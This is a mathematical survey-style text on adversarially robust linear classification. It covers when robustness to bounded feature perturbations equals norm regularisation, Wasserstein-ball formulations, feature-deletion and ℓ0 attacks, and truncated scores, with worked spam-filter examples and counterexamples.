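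*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) derives this formula for hinge and logistic loss under any norm. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) proves it for hinge loss and ℓ2 changes, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For ℓ2 changes, the worst case is δ = −yεw/‖w‖₂, which moves a correctly classified input straight towards the boundary. Movement parallel to the boundary would use up part of the budget without affecting the margin.

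With w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, ℓ∞ changes can reduce the margin by at most 0.7, ℓ2 changes by at most 0.5 and ℓ1 changes by at most 0.4. These limits don't depend on the example's features or label.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the fall also grows with the number of features, as long as the average size of the weights stays the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this to explain why many tiny changes can add up to a large one. The paper reports a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original images, but 99% after an attack that shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the most harmful direction.

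Training with the same budget for every example means minimising Σᵢ loss(mᵢ − ε‖w‖_*), which no longer contains a maximum over δ. The norm still has kinks, which gradient methods handle badly, so Shen and colleagues replace it with a new variable u and require ‖w‖_* ≤ u. A larger u only increases the loss, so minimising the loss pushes u down to the norm. If a gradient step breaks the constraint, the solver moves to the nearest point that satisfies it. With the ℓ2 norm, for example, it moves from w = (3, 4) and u = 1 to w = (1.8, 2.4) and u = 3.

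Ginodi describes an alternative that needs only an ordinary SVM solver. This method shifts every training point to its worst position for the current weights, trains an SVM on the shifted points, and repeats both steps.

With more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Shen and colleagues show that the multi-class hinge loss still has an exact formula, in which the score margin of the correct class y over another class j is reduced by ε‖wⱼ − w_y‖_*. They obtain only an upper bound of this kind for multi-class logistic loss. A plain ℓ1 penalty is even cruder. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it treats each class's score as if the adversary could attack it separately, although a single δ usually can't be the worst change for all of them.

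### When the norm can move outside the loss

In the formula for one example the norm is inside the loss, whereas regularised training adds it outside. Write a for ε‖w‖_*. The two versions of the hinge loss are max(0, 1 − m + a) and max(0, 1 − m) + a. For a = 0.5 they give:

| Margin before the change | Norm inside the hinge | Norm outside the hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
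| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The versions give the same loss whenever the margin is at most 1, because every unit of lost margin then adds one unit of loss. If an example's margin drops from 2 to 1.5, its hinge loss is still zero, but the outside version adds 0.5 to the loss. Moving the norm outside therefore never lowers the loss, and it raises the loss for examples with margins above 1.

Logistic loss always rises by less than one unit for each unit of lost margin, so the two versions never agree exactly unless a = 0. The rise is close to one unit only for badly misclassified examples, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. At a margin of −3, the two versions give 3.53 and 3.55. At a margin of 2, they give 0.20 and 0.63. Goodfellow and colleagues consider this the most important difference between adversarial training and ℓ1 weight decay, another name for an ℓ1 penalty. In adversarial training,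 the effect of the norm can fade once the model makes confident predictions, but weight decay continues to penalise the weights. They add that the model may never become that confident, and that adversarial training makes underfitting worse if the model already underfits the data.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) examines the same logistic regression model during training, with ε = 0.25. The model starts with random weights and fits poorly, so its loss stays in the nearly linear range for much of training. In that range, the ℓ1 norm acts as if it were outside the loss, so adversarial training and an ℓ1 penalty can behave alike even though their objectives differ.

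With the hinge loss, a per-example budget therefore acts as a norm penalty only for weights that give every example a margin of at most 1. For those weights, the summed worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus nε‖w‖_*.

### The theorem for a total budget

An exact penalty appears when the examples share one budget. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor's theorem says that if the training data are not separable, then for every w and b

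max over ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖w‖_*.

Xu and colleagues limit the changes using the dual norm ‖·‖*, so their penalty is c‖w‖. The theorem is the same because the dual of a dual norm is the original norm, as Bertsimas and Copenhaver note in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014).

**Upper bound.** Suppose the adversary perturbs example i by δᵢ, and let εᵢ = ‖δᵢ‖. By the formula for one example, the loss on example i is at most max(0, 1 − mᵢ + εᵢ‖w‖_*). Since εᵢ‖w‖_* is nonnegative, this is at most max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + εᵢ‖w‖_*. The εᵢ sum to at most c, so the total loss is at most the right-hand side of the theorem. This bound holds for any data, separable or not.

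**Lower bound.** We still need an attack that raises the loss by this much. Let t be an example with a margin of at most 1. An attack that uses the whole budget on t can lower its margin by c‖w‖_*. Because the margin started at 1 or below, the loss on t then rises by exactly c‖w‖_*. The other losses don't change, so the total loss equals the right-hand side.

The lower bound is the step that uses non-separability. When no linear classifier labels the data without error, every choice of w and b leaves at least one example with a margin of zero or less, so a suitable t always exists. On separable data, some classifiers give every example a margin above 1, and for them the equality fails whenever c and w are both nonzero. Xu and colleagues choose an example with a negative margin, which doesn't exist when w and b are both zero, but the argument needs only a margin of at most 1.

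Three emails illustrate the theorem. The filter has weights (3, 4) and bias −3.5, the total budget is c = 1, and the ℓ2 norm measures the changes. One spam email and one legitimate email contain both words, so the data are non-separable. Another legitimate email contains neither word. The table gives each email's hinge loss.

| Adversary's spending | Spam, both words | Legitimate, neither word | Legitimate, both words | Total |
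|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1/3 on each email | 0 | 0 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| All on the spam email | 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 7 |
| All on the misclassified email | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The theorem predicts a worst case of 4.5 + 1 × 5 = 9.5, and the last row reaches it. That attack doesn't cause a new mistake, since the filter had already blocked the legitimate email. Using the whole budget on the spam email causes a second mistake but raises the total hinge loss less. An adversary who maximises hinge loss may therefore choose a different attack from one who maximises the number of mistakes.

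The summed hinge loss is never less than the number of errors, so the upper bound still limits the classifier to at most Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖w‖_* errors for any changes within the budget. A limit of 9.5 errors on three emails is useless, but training wouldn't produce these weights. It could set both weights to zero and b to −1, which gives a total of 2. This is the lowest possible total, because the two emails with both words always have a combined loss of at least 2. That classifier labels every email legitimate, so no change to the features can change its output.

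The equality holds for every w and b, so it still holds if we add any function of w and b to both sides. Xu and colleagues include such a function in their theorem. A learner who already uses a norm penalty and also prepares for perturbations within a total budget therefore ends up with both penalties. Xu and colleagues also extend the theorem to kernels and use it in a new proof that SVMs are consistent.

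### Earlier results for regression

Researchers had already found similar results for regression. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) minimised the worst-case least-squares error when the uncertainty in the data is bounded. They interpreted their method as Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises the size of the coefficients. Bertsimas and Copenhaver credit them with the first study of when robust training and regularisation coincide.

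Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove a general version for regression. Let z be the vector of residuals, the differences between targets and predictions, and let β be the coefficients. A norm g measures the overall error, and the adversary may add to the data any matrix Δ that satisfies g(Δv) ≤ λh(v) for every v, where h is another norm. The worst-case error is then exactly g(z) + λh(β). As before, the triangle inequality gives an upper bound, and an attack reaches it. If the residuals aren't all zero, this attack changes each example in proportion to its residual, whereas the attack on the hinge loss changes only one example.

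The regression theorem does not require an assumption like non-separability, because even a perfect fit gets worse as soon as the adversary shifts a prediction. Hinge loss, by contrast, stays at zero until a margin falls below 1. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also show that robust regression and penalised regression are not equivalent in general, so equivalence depends on which perturbations the adversary can choose as well as on the loss.

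Xu and colleagues say that Bertsimas and Fertis (2008) independently found the equivalence for linear classification. Fertis aims to formalise the links between robustness and regularisation, with the lasso and SVMs as examples, in *A robust optimization approach to statistical estimation problems*, an MIT thesis that Bertsimas supervised.

### Different adversaries, same penalty

The upper and lower bounds rely on different perturbations available to the adversary, so the theorem also holds for constraints other than a total budget. Xu and colleagues begin with a set N₀ of changes to a single example. The set must contain zero, and for every w the largest value of w·δ over δ in N₀ must be finite and equal to the largest value of −w·δ. Balls in any norm and ellipsoids meet these conditions when centred on zero.

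Their theorem then applies to every uncertainty set U that meets two requirements:

- U lets the adversary apply any change in N₀ to any one example while leaving the others alone.
- Every attack in U has the form (α₁δ₁, …, αₙδₙ), where each δᵢ is in N₀ and the shares αᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1.

The proof of the lower bound uses only the first requirement, and the proof of the upper bound uses only the second. The penalty is always the largest value of w·δ over N₀, which equals c‖w‖_* when N₀ is the set of all changes of size at most c.

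Very different adversaries can therefore lead to the same penalty. One may divide c freely among the examples, while another may change only one example. Xu and colleagues give a third, limited by Σᵢ √(c‖δᵢ‖) ≤ c. This adversary can change one example by c, but if it changes all n examples equally, the changes add up to only c/n. The worst attack in all these sets changes a single example, so we can't tell from a norm penalty how its implied adversary would spread the changes.

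Giving every example the full budget c violates the second requirement. The worst-case loss can then be as high as the ordinary loss plus nc‖w‖_*, so the coefficient of the norm can grow with the size of the training set. For the three emails above, a separate budget of 1 each gives losses of 2.5, 2.5 and 9.5, or 14.5 in total. This is lower than the ordinary loss plus nc‖w‖_*, which is 4.5 + 15 = 19.5, because part of the perturbation to each of the two correctly classified emails reduces its margin without adding any loss.

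### What the choice of norm means

The dual norm determines which penalty corresponds to each kind of change. For the ℓp norms, defined by ‖v‖ₚ = (Σⱼ|vⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), Bertsimas and Copenhaver state that the dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

| Limit on the changes | Penalty on the weights | Penalty for w = (3, 4) and c = 1 | Tendency of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 7 | Many are exactly zero |
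| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 5 | Small, but few are exactly zero |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 4 | Many share the largest absolute value |
| ℓp | ℓq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1 | 5.58 for p = 3 | Depends on p |
| Ellipsoid, Σⱼ(δⱼ/sⱼ)² ≤ c² | c√(Σⱼ(sⱼwⱼ)²) | 6.32 for s = (2, 0.5) | Smaller where sⱼ is large |

The last column follows from how much the penalty grows when a feature gets a little more weight. An ℓ1 penalty grows by c for each unit of absolute weight added, however small the weight already is, so a feature that lowers the loss by less than c per unit gets no weight. Under an ℓ2 penalty, the first bit of weight on a feature adds almost nothing to the penalty as long as other features already have some weight, so even weak features usually receive a little. An ℓ∞ penalty doesn't grow when a weight below the largest one increases, so weights tend to rise to a common limit.

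An ℓ∞ adversary can shift all features at once, so dividing a weight between two features gives no protection. With ε = 0.1, the weights (7, 0) and (3.5, 3.5) both lose 0.7 of margin. An ℓ1 adversary would put the whole change on one feature, which reduces the margin by 0.7 for (7, 0) but only 0.35 for (3.5, 3.5). A sparse classifier, which has few non-zero weights, can therefore resist slight changes to every feature and still be vulnerable to a large change in one.

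Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) apply the theorem to choose a penalty for a given attacker in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. They use the ℓ1 norm to model a spammer who wants to change as few words as possible, which calls for an ℓ∞ penalty. They use the ℓ2 norm to model an attacker on images, who may prefer small changes to many pixels, which look like a slight blur. Security researchers had already recommended evenly spread weights as a rule of thumb, and the theorem specifies when the rule applies and what "even" should mean.

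Sparse weights, however, save time and memory on small devices, so Demontis and colleagues propose the penalty (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1. By duality, this compromise corresponds to an adversary with a total budget of c, which can shift every feature of one example by up to c(1 − ρ) and then make further changes whose absolute values add up to at most cρ.

An ellipsoid is suitable when some features vary more than others. Dividing each change δⱼ by its scale sⱼ turns the ellipsoid into an ordinary ℓ2 ball and multiplies each weight by sⱼ, which gives the weighted penalty in the table. The penalty on a weight of a given size is then larger for noisier features. Xu and colleagues use this to explain the common practice of rescaling features to similar variances before training. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty on the rescaled data protects against disturbances that are larger, in the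 original units, for features with a larger spread. This is sensible if the features with a larger spread are also noisier. But a feature can vary widely because it is informative, and rescaling then protects against more noise than the feature has.

### Squared penalties and the size of the budget

The theorem produces the penalty c‖w‖_*, but the usual SVM minimises ½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ). Suppose its solution w̄ is not zero. Dividing the objective by C leaves the summed hinge loss plus ‖w‖₂²/(2C), and the gradient of this penalty at w̄ is w̄/C. The gradient of c‖w‖₂ at the same point is cw̄/‖w̄‖₂. They are equal if

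c = ‖w̄‖₂/C.

Both objectives are convex, so w̄ also minimises the objective with the unsquared penalty for this value of c. For example, an SVM with C = 10 and weights (3, 4) is optimal against a total ℓ2 budget of 0.5 if its training data are not separable. The budget depends on the learned weights, so an engineer who sets C cannot know the budget before training.

The total budget c also depends on the number of examples, n. Software often minimises the average hinge loss plus λ‖w‖₂, which corresponds to c = nλ. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the budget is 10.

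Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to choose c from knowledge of the disturbance instead of by cross-validation. If one can simulate the disturbance, one can set c so that the disturbance's total size stays below c with, say, 95% probability. With at least that probability, the summed hinge loss on the disturbed data is no more than the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖_*. Alternatively, one can put a probability distribution on the total disturbance and minimise the average of the worst-case losses. Each of these losses is the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖_*, so their average has the same form, with c replaced by its expected value. For example, if the total is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the coefficient is 4.

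When nothing is known about the disturbance, they propose splitting the training data in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. The differences between the halves indicate a suitable norm and a value for c. But these differences also include ordinary variation between examples, so the estimate may be much larger than the noise or tampering that the classifier will face.

Ginodi objects that c is still hard to set because it describes the whole dataset, while engineers usually know the noise in a single measurement. His method replaces each training point with a Gaussian distribution whose shape the adversary chooses. The method's parameter is the amount of noise per example, which engineers could estimate from the sensor or process that produces the data.

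## Counterexamples in linear classification

Xu and colleagues' theorem assumes non-separable data, a symmetric adversary, and features that can take any value. Small examples show what goes wrong without each assumption and, in one case, how to fix the problem.

### Separable data

Suppose there are two training points with one feature each, x = 2 with label +1 and x = −2 with label −1. Let b = 0, and give the adversary a total budget of c = 0.5. Both margins are 2w, and for positive w the adversary can lower one of them to 1.5w. If w is at least 2/3, that margin is still at least 1, so the worst-case hinge loss is zero and all these values of w are equally optimal for robust training.

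The penalised objective, 2 max(0, 1 − 2w) + 0.5w, falls until w = 1/2, where both margins are exactly 1, and then rises. Its minimum is therefore 0.25.

| w | Both margins | Worst-case loss | Ordinary loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two columns separate as soon as the margins pass 1. Suppose that all margins in some dataset exceed 1 and that the smallest is m. The ordinary hinge loss is then zero, and the penalised objective equals c‖w‖_*. The adversary has to remove m − 1 of margin before he causes any loss at all. Attacking a second example would mean paying such a toll twice, so he puts the whole budget on the example with the smallest margin. The worst-case loss is max(0, c‖w‖_* − (m − 1)), and the gap between the two objectives is

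min(c‖w‖_*, m − 1).

For w = 0.6 this gives min(0.3, 0.2) = 0.2, as in the table.

With one feature and no bias, only the scale of w differs, so w = 1/2 and w = 2/3 make the same decisions. With more features, the decisions can differ too. Suppose we add a second feature that is zero for both training points and measure changes with the ℓ2 norm. The penalised problem picks (0.5, 0), because weight on the second feature would raise the penalty without raising any margin. Robust training can equally return (1, 1), whose margins of 2 fall to no less than 1.29 under attack. A new input (1, −2) scores 0.5 with the first set of weights and −1 with the second. The penalty keeps weight off a feature that is always zero in the training data, but robust training against this adversary does not require this.

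### When separability matters

How serious this is depends on the size of the budget. Let γ be the largest geometric margin that any linear classifier achieves on the training data, measured in the norm that limits the changes. In the two-point example, γ is 2.

If c is larger than γ, the two problems have the same solutions even though the data are separable. To see this, take any classifier whose smallest margin m exceeds 1, and divide w and b by m. The smallest margin becomes 1, and the worst-case loss drops by

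(m − 1)(c‖w‖_*/m − 1).

This is positive because m/‖w‖_* is a geometric margin, which can't exceed γ, and γ is less than c. Shrinking such a classifier also lowers the penalised objective. The best classifier for either problem therefore has a margin of at most 1 on some example, and the two objectives agree for such classifiers.

If c is smaller than γ, many different classifiers achieve zero loss in robust training, and minimising the penalised objective selects the one with the largest geometric margin. Let h be the summed hinge loss of any classifier. If h is at least 1, the penalised objective exceeds c/γ, because c/γ is below 1. If h is below 1, every margin is at least 1 − h, so dividing w and b by 1 − h gives margins of at least 1. By the definition of γ, ‖w‖_* is then at least (1 − h)/γ, so the penalised objective is at least h + (1 − h)c/γ. This bound is smallest at h = 0, where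 it equals c/γ, and a classifier with geometric margin γ achieves it. For the two points, c/γ = 0.25.

Multiplying the penalised solution by γ/(γ − c) makes its worst-case loss zero too. Here the factor is 4/3, which turns 1/2 into 2/3. So on separable data with a small budget, the norm penalty still picks, from all the directions that survive the attack, the one that would survive the largest attack. But it wrongly adds c‖w‖_* to the loss for protection that the data already provide.

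Training sets with more features than examples are almost always separable, so the separable case is common in text and image classification. For example, a set of a hundred images with 784 pixels each is usually separable.

### Losses without a steepest point

For other losses, separability is the wrong thing to check. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, give a more general condition: for every w, at least one training example must lie where the loss has its steepest slope. The condition for three losses is as follows:

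- Hinge loss is steepest at all margins below 1, so some example must have such a margin whatever w is. This is non-separability again.
- A smoothed hinge loss, which curves between margins of 0 and 1, is steepest only at negative margins. Some example must lie on the wrong side of the boundary.
- Logistic loss gets steeper as the margin falls but never reaches its limiting slope of 1, so no dataset meets the condition.

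With logistic loss, a total budget never gives an exact norm penalty for non-zero weights. For the two points with w = 1 and c = 0.5, the worst attack raises the summed logistic loss by 0.07, while the penalty adds 0.5. The penalty is still an upper bound on the increase in loss, as it is for hinge loss on separable data.

For linear classifiers, it seems possible to compute the worst case efficiently even when the condition given by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues fails, although they write that no efficient method is known. The classifiers' losses are convex, so they are largest at a corner of the set of permitted attacks. Every corner puts the whole budget on one example, so it is enough to try the n examples one at a time.

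### Limiting the average distance

The same authors restore exact equality by also letting the adversary split examples. They treat the training set as a probability distribution with weight 1/n on each example, and the adversary may move part of an example's weight and leave the rest where it was. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total, over all ways of turning one into the other, of weight moved times distance moved. The adversary may choose any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training data, a set called a Wasserstein ball. A total budget of c corresponds to ρ = c/n.

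If features can take any real value, labels cannot change and the loss is convex with a steepest slope of 1, then

worst-case average loss = ordinary average loss + ρ‖w‖_*.

This holds for hinge loss and logistic loss, on separable and non-separable data alike. The upper bound works as before: moving a share of an example by some distance raises the average loss by at most that share times the distance times ‖w‖_*. To reach the bound, the adversary moves a tiny share very far. Take the two points again, with w = 1, and let him spend the whole budget of 0.5 on part of the example at x = 2:

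| Share moved | Distance | New position | Hinge loss there | Share × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 50 | −48 | 49 | 0.49 |

If the adversary moves a share η of one example, the added loss is 0.5 − η once the moved part has a margin below 1. As η shrinks, the added loss approaches 0.5, which equals the penalty c|w|, though no single attack reaches it. The adversary still has to lower the margin by m − 1 before the loss starts to rise, but only on a vanishing share of one example. So w = 1/2 is also the solution to the robust problem. The same argument works for logistic loss because its slope is almost 1 at very negative margins.

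This makes the norm penalty exact, but it implies a strange adversary that leaves nearly all of the data unchanged and turns a tiny fraction of one example into something no one has ever seen. This formulation is a less convincing model of spammers who drop a word than the total budget it replaces.

Later work shows which parts of the result are special to linear classifiers. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, relates the Wasserstein worst case to the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. The loss can rise by at most this constant times the ball's radius. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) states that the exact penalty form doesn't hold in general, and that whether it does depends largely on where the function attains its Lipschitz constant. A linear classifier avoids this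 difficulty because its loss stays steep however far the data move in the harmful direction. Squared loss has no maximum slope, so its worst case under this budget is infinite, as Stefansson and colleagues point out.

The equivalence with a norm penalty can also fail when the adversary is allowed to flip labels. Suppose flipping a label counts as much as moving an example by 1. With w = 1, flipping the label of x = 2 changes its margin from 2 to −2 and its hinge loss from 0 to 3. If the total change is limited to 0.5, the adversary can flip half of the example, which adds 1.5 to the summed loss, three times the norm penalty. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues observe that ordinary regularisation implicitly treats every label as correct, an assumption they consider untenable in most applications.

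### Features with limits

An attack can't move 1% of an example to −48 if the feature can't go below −2. If both points must stay between −2 and 2 and w is still 1, the most efficient attack moves part of the example at 2 to −2, where its hinge loss is 3. The distance is 4, so the budget of 0.5 is enough to move a share of 1/8. The loss then rises by 0.375 instead of 0.5, so the norm penalty is again only an upper bound.

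Binary features are an extreme case in which no penalty that depends only on the weights, whatever its size, can always match the robust loss. Suppose that the only feature records whether an email contains the word "prize", that w = 1 and b = 0, and that the budget is large enough to add or remove the word. If the training set is one spam email that contains the word, its hinge loss is 0, and removing the word raises it to 1. If the training set is one spam email without the word, its hinge loss is already 1, and adding the word would only lower it. The penalty would therefore have to be 1 on the first dataset and 0 on the second, even though the weight is the same.

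Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023) prove this much more generally in *It's All in the Mix*. Their theorem covers any non-constant loss that is convex and Lipschitz continuous, any number of training examples, and any mixture of unbounded continuous features and discrete ones. They show that for a large enough Wasserstein ball, no regulariser added to the ordinary loss gives the worst-case loss, even when labels can't change. Here "regulariser" has to mean a function chosen without looking at the data, because on a fixed dataset one can always define a penalty as the worst-case loss minus the ordinary loss, which explains nothing.

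The limits on the features cause the trouble more than the gaps between their values do. Belbasi and colleagues also prove that letting a 0/1 feature take every value between 0 and 1 leaves the optimal value and the solutions unchanged, provided the distance measure is suitable. Similarly, the adversary in FDROP gains nothing from deleting a fraction of a feature.

Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, tested what happens when one ignores the limits and uses the norm penalty anyway. Their simulation had a single feature equal to −1 or +1 and a true weight of 1. When they treated the feature as continuous, the worst-case distribution for 250 examples gave some probability to a feature value of 15,312. Guarding against such values shrank the estimated weight so much that the true value lay outside the middle 70% of the estimates at every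 sample size. However, the budget came from a formula, and cross-validation could have chosen a smaller one.

Belbasi and colleagues generated problems with 20 training examples and 20 binary features, chose the radius of the ball by cross-validation, and varied how many features the method treated as binary. For the six losses they tried, the loss on new data tended to fall as that number increased.

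On real data the advantage is smaller and less consistent. Selvi and colleagues compared methods on 14 public datasets with only categorical features, averaging over 100 random splits. On 12 of them, one of the four variants of their robust logistic regression had the lowest error or tied for it. Some of those wins may be luck, since there were four variants, but they report that seven were statistically significant against every rival. On a lymphography dataset, ordinary logistic regression had an error rate of 21.2%, an ℓ1 penalty reduced this to 17.4%, and the best robust variant reached 16.7%. Even a method that models the adversary exactly can benefit from regularisation. On an audiology dataset, the robust method without a penalty did no better than ordinary logistic regression, at around 14%, while an ℓ1 penalty alone brought the error down to 3.1% and combining the two gave 2.8%.

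The exact model also takes more computation, since the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of discrete features. Both papers avoid listing them all. For each training example, their algorithms find the most harmful new value of each feature, sort the features by harm, and consider changing only the first feature, then the first two, and so on. The solver then adds the constraint that the current weights violate most, and the process repeats. Sorting finds the worst case here for the same reason as in FDROP.

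### Which penalty deletion resembles

Deletion combines several of these difficulties. Globerson and Roweis showed that the adversary removes the largest contributions to an example's margin. If he may delete up to K features, the loss of margin is

D = the sum of the K largest positive values of ywⱼxⱼ,

or the sum of all the positive values if there are fewer than K. This depends on the example as well as on w, and it only ever counts evidence for the correct label. A norm of w does neither.

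Suppose every feature lies between −1 and 1. Each contribution is then at most |wⱼ| in absolute value, so D is at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, which is the top-K norm of w. This norm is the worst-case effect of a stronger adversary, who may change each feature by up to 1 in either direction as long as the absolute changes add up to at most K. This adversary can also delete any K features, since each deletion changes a feature by at most 1.

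The filter with weights 3 for "free" and 4 for "hurricane" and a bias of −3.5 shows how loose the bound can be. Its top-K norm is 4 for K = 1. The table compares the true worst case with two approximations, one that subtracts the norm from every margin inside the hinge loss and one that adds the norm outside the loss.

| Email | Margin | Hinge loss | After the worst deletion | Norm inside | Norm outside |
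|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, both words | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Spam, only "free" | −0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Legitimate, both words | −3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Legitimate, neither word | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Total | | 6 | 10.5 | 17 | 22 |

Deletion raises the total loss by 4.5, whereas the penalty outside the hinge raises it by 16. More than half of the difference comes from the two legitimate emails, whose loss deletion can't increase.

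D equals the top-K norm only if the K features with the largest absolute weights all have the value 1 or −1 and all support the correct label. With 0/1 features and no ties between absolute weights, this can't happen in both classes. It happens for a spam email only if those K weights are all positive and the email contains all K words, and for a legitimate email only if the weights are all negative. If features take the values 1 and −1, D can equal the norm in both classes. For example, suppose x = (1, 1) has label +1 and x = (−1, −1) has label −1, with w = (0.4, 0.4), b = 0 and K = 1. Both margins are 0.8, and one deletion lowers either to 0.4, so each hinge loss rises by 0.4, which is the top-K norm. Adding the penalty outside the hinge is correct here because the margins are also no greater than 1. With weights of (2, 2), both margins are 4 and a deletion adds no hinge loss, but the penalty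 is 2 per example.

No other norm equals the extra loss on every dataset either. A single spam email with x = 1 shows this when b = 0 and K = 1. If w = 1, deleting the word raises the hinge loss from 0 to 1. If w = −1, the loss is already 2 and deleting the word would lower it to 1, so the adversary leaves the word in. The extra loss is therefore 1 for w = 1 and 0 for w = −1, but every norm gives w and −w the same value. Penalties that aren't norms fail too, by the argument about the word "prize".

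Even if its value is allowed to be wrong, no single norm penalty added to the ordinary hinge loss always leads to the same weights as FDROP. FDROP's solution for the single training point (2, 1, 1), with K = 1 and C = 1, was (0.25, 0.5, 0.5). By symmetry, its solution for (1, 2, 1) is (0.5, 0.25, 0.5). Suppose that training with the ordinary hinge loss and some norm penalty, again without a bias, gave weights in these proportions on both datasets. With one training point, such training always chooses weights with the smallest possible norm for their margin. On the first point, the two weight vectors have margins of 1.5 and 1.75, so the first vector's norm must be at least a seventh smaller than the second's. On the second point, the margins are swapped, so the second vector's norm must be at least a seventh smaller than the first's. These requirements contradict each other, even if the penalty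 strength differs between the datasets.

This supports Globerson and Roweis's argument that regularisation is too generic to protect against deletion specifically. With a top-K penalty, the penalised total is still an upper bound on the number of training errors that deletion can cause. But it can overstate the damage several times over, so training with it may sacrifice accuracy to protect against attacks that deletion cannot produce.

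### Changing K features without a limit

A broken sensor or a hostile user may replace a feature's value with any number, not just zero. In *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features*, Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019) study an adversary who can set up to a fixed number of features to any values, and can pick different features for each input. They add that this model suits categorical features, which have no natural measure of the size of a change. Researchers call this an ℓ0 attack, because ℓ0 counts the entries that change and ignores how much they change.

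A linear classifier is not robust to unlimited changes in even one feature with a nonzero weight. If an input has a margin of 10 and a feature has a weight of 0.001, moving that feature by a little over 10,000 in the wrong direction reverses the decision. A smaller weight only increases the required change. If any feature can be altered this way, the worst-case hinge loss is infinite unless every weight is zero, so no finite penalty on the weights can match it.

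Limits on the features help in this case. If every feature is 0 or 1, the adversary can delete or insert words, but each change lowers the margin by at most |wⱼ|, so the top-K norm is again an upper bound on the total reduction. Insertion also makes legitimate emails vulnerable. Adding "hurricane" to the legitimate email with neither word lowers its margin from 3.5 to −0.5.

Without such limits, the score itself has to change. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani propose truncation in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021). The classifier computes all the products wⱼxⱼ, discards the K largest and the K smallest, and adds up the rest. With K = 0, this sum is the ordinary score. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains that truncation removes outliers the adversary may have caused.

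For example, let the five products for an input with label +1 be 3, 2, 1, 1 and −1, with b = 0 and K = 1:

| Attack | Plain score | Truncated score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 |
| Change the −1 to −100 | −93 | 4 |
| Change the 3 to −100 | −97 | 1 |

In the last row, the classifier discards the −100, which is the smallest product, and the 2, which is the largest now that the adversary has removed the 3. No other change to a single feature does more harm.

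This is an instance of an exact rule that connects truncation to feature deletion. When d is greater than 2K, the lowest margin an adversary can produce under a truncated score by changing K features without limit equals the margin of the plain score after the most harmful deletion of exactly 2K features. The adversary achieves this by making the K largest contributions extremely negative. Truncation then discards those K and the next K largest, which leaves the d − 2K smallest of the original contributions. The adversary can't lower the margin further, because altering K numbers in a sorted list moves each position by at most K places. The smallest number that truncation keeps, in position K + 1, is therefore at least as large as the smallest original contribution, the next is at least as large as the second smallest, and so on.

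It follows that FDROP with 2K in place of K minimises the worst-case hinge loss of a truncated classifier, plus the usual ½‖w‖². The right version to use here is the original quadratic program, which forces the adversary to delete exactly the stated number of features. Using its weights this way also requires truncating the score at prediction time, since the plain score is still unprotected.

Truncation needs many weakly informative features. With K = 1, it already discards both words in the two-word filter, leaving nothing to classify with. For a larger example, suppose there are 1,000 features whose contributions to the margin are independent normal variables with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1. The plain margin is around 200. If the adversary can change 10 features, the truncated margin falls to about 148 in the worst case, which is still large. If the adversary can change 50, it falls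 to about 5, and the adversary can make the classifier err on nearly half of all inputs.

Delgosha and colleagues prove more than this for similar data, in which the features of each class follow a normal distribution and the two class means are opposite. Their classifier, FilTrun, filters out non-robust features and then truncates the score. When the features are independent within each class, its error under attack approaches, as the number of features grows, the lowest any classifier could achieve. They leave open how close it comes when features are correlated. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines truncation with adversarial training and also proves nearly optimal error for independent normal features. Words in emails and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so neither proof covers the applications that motivated FDROP.

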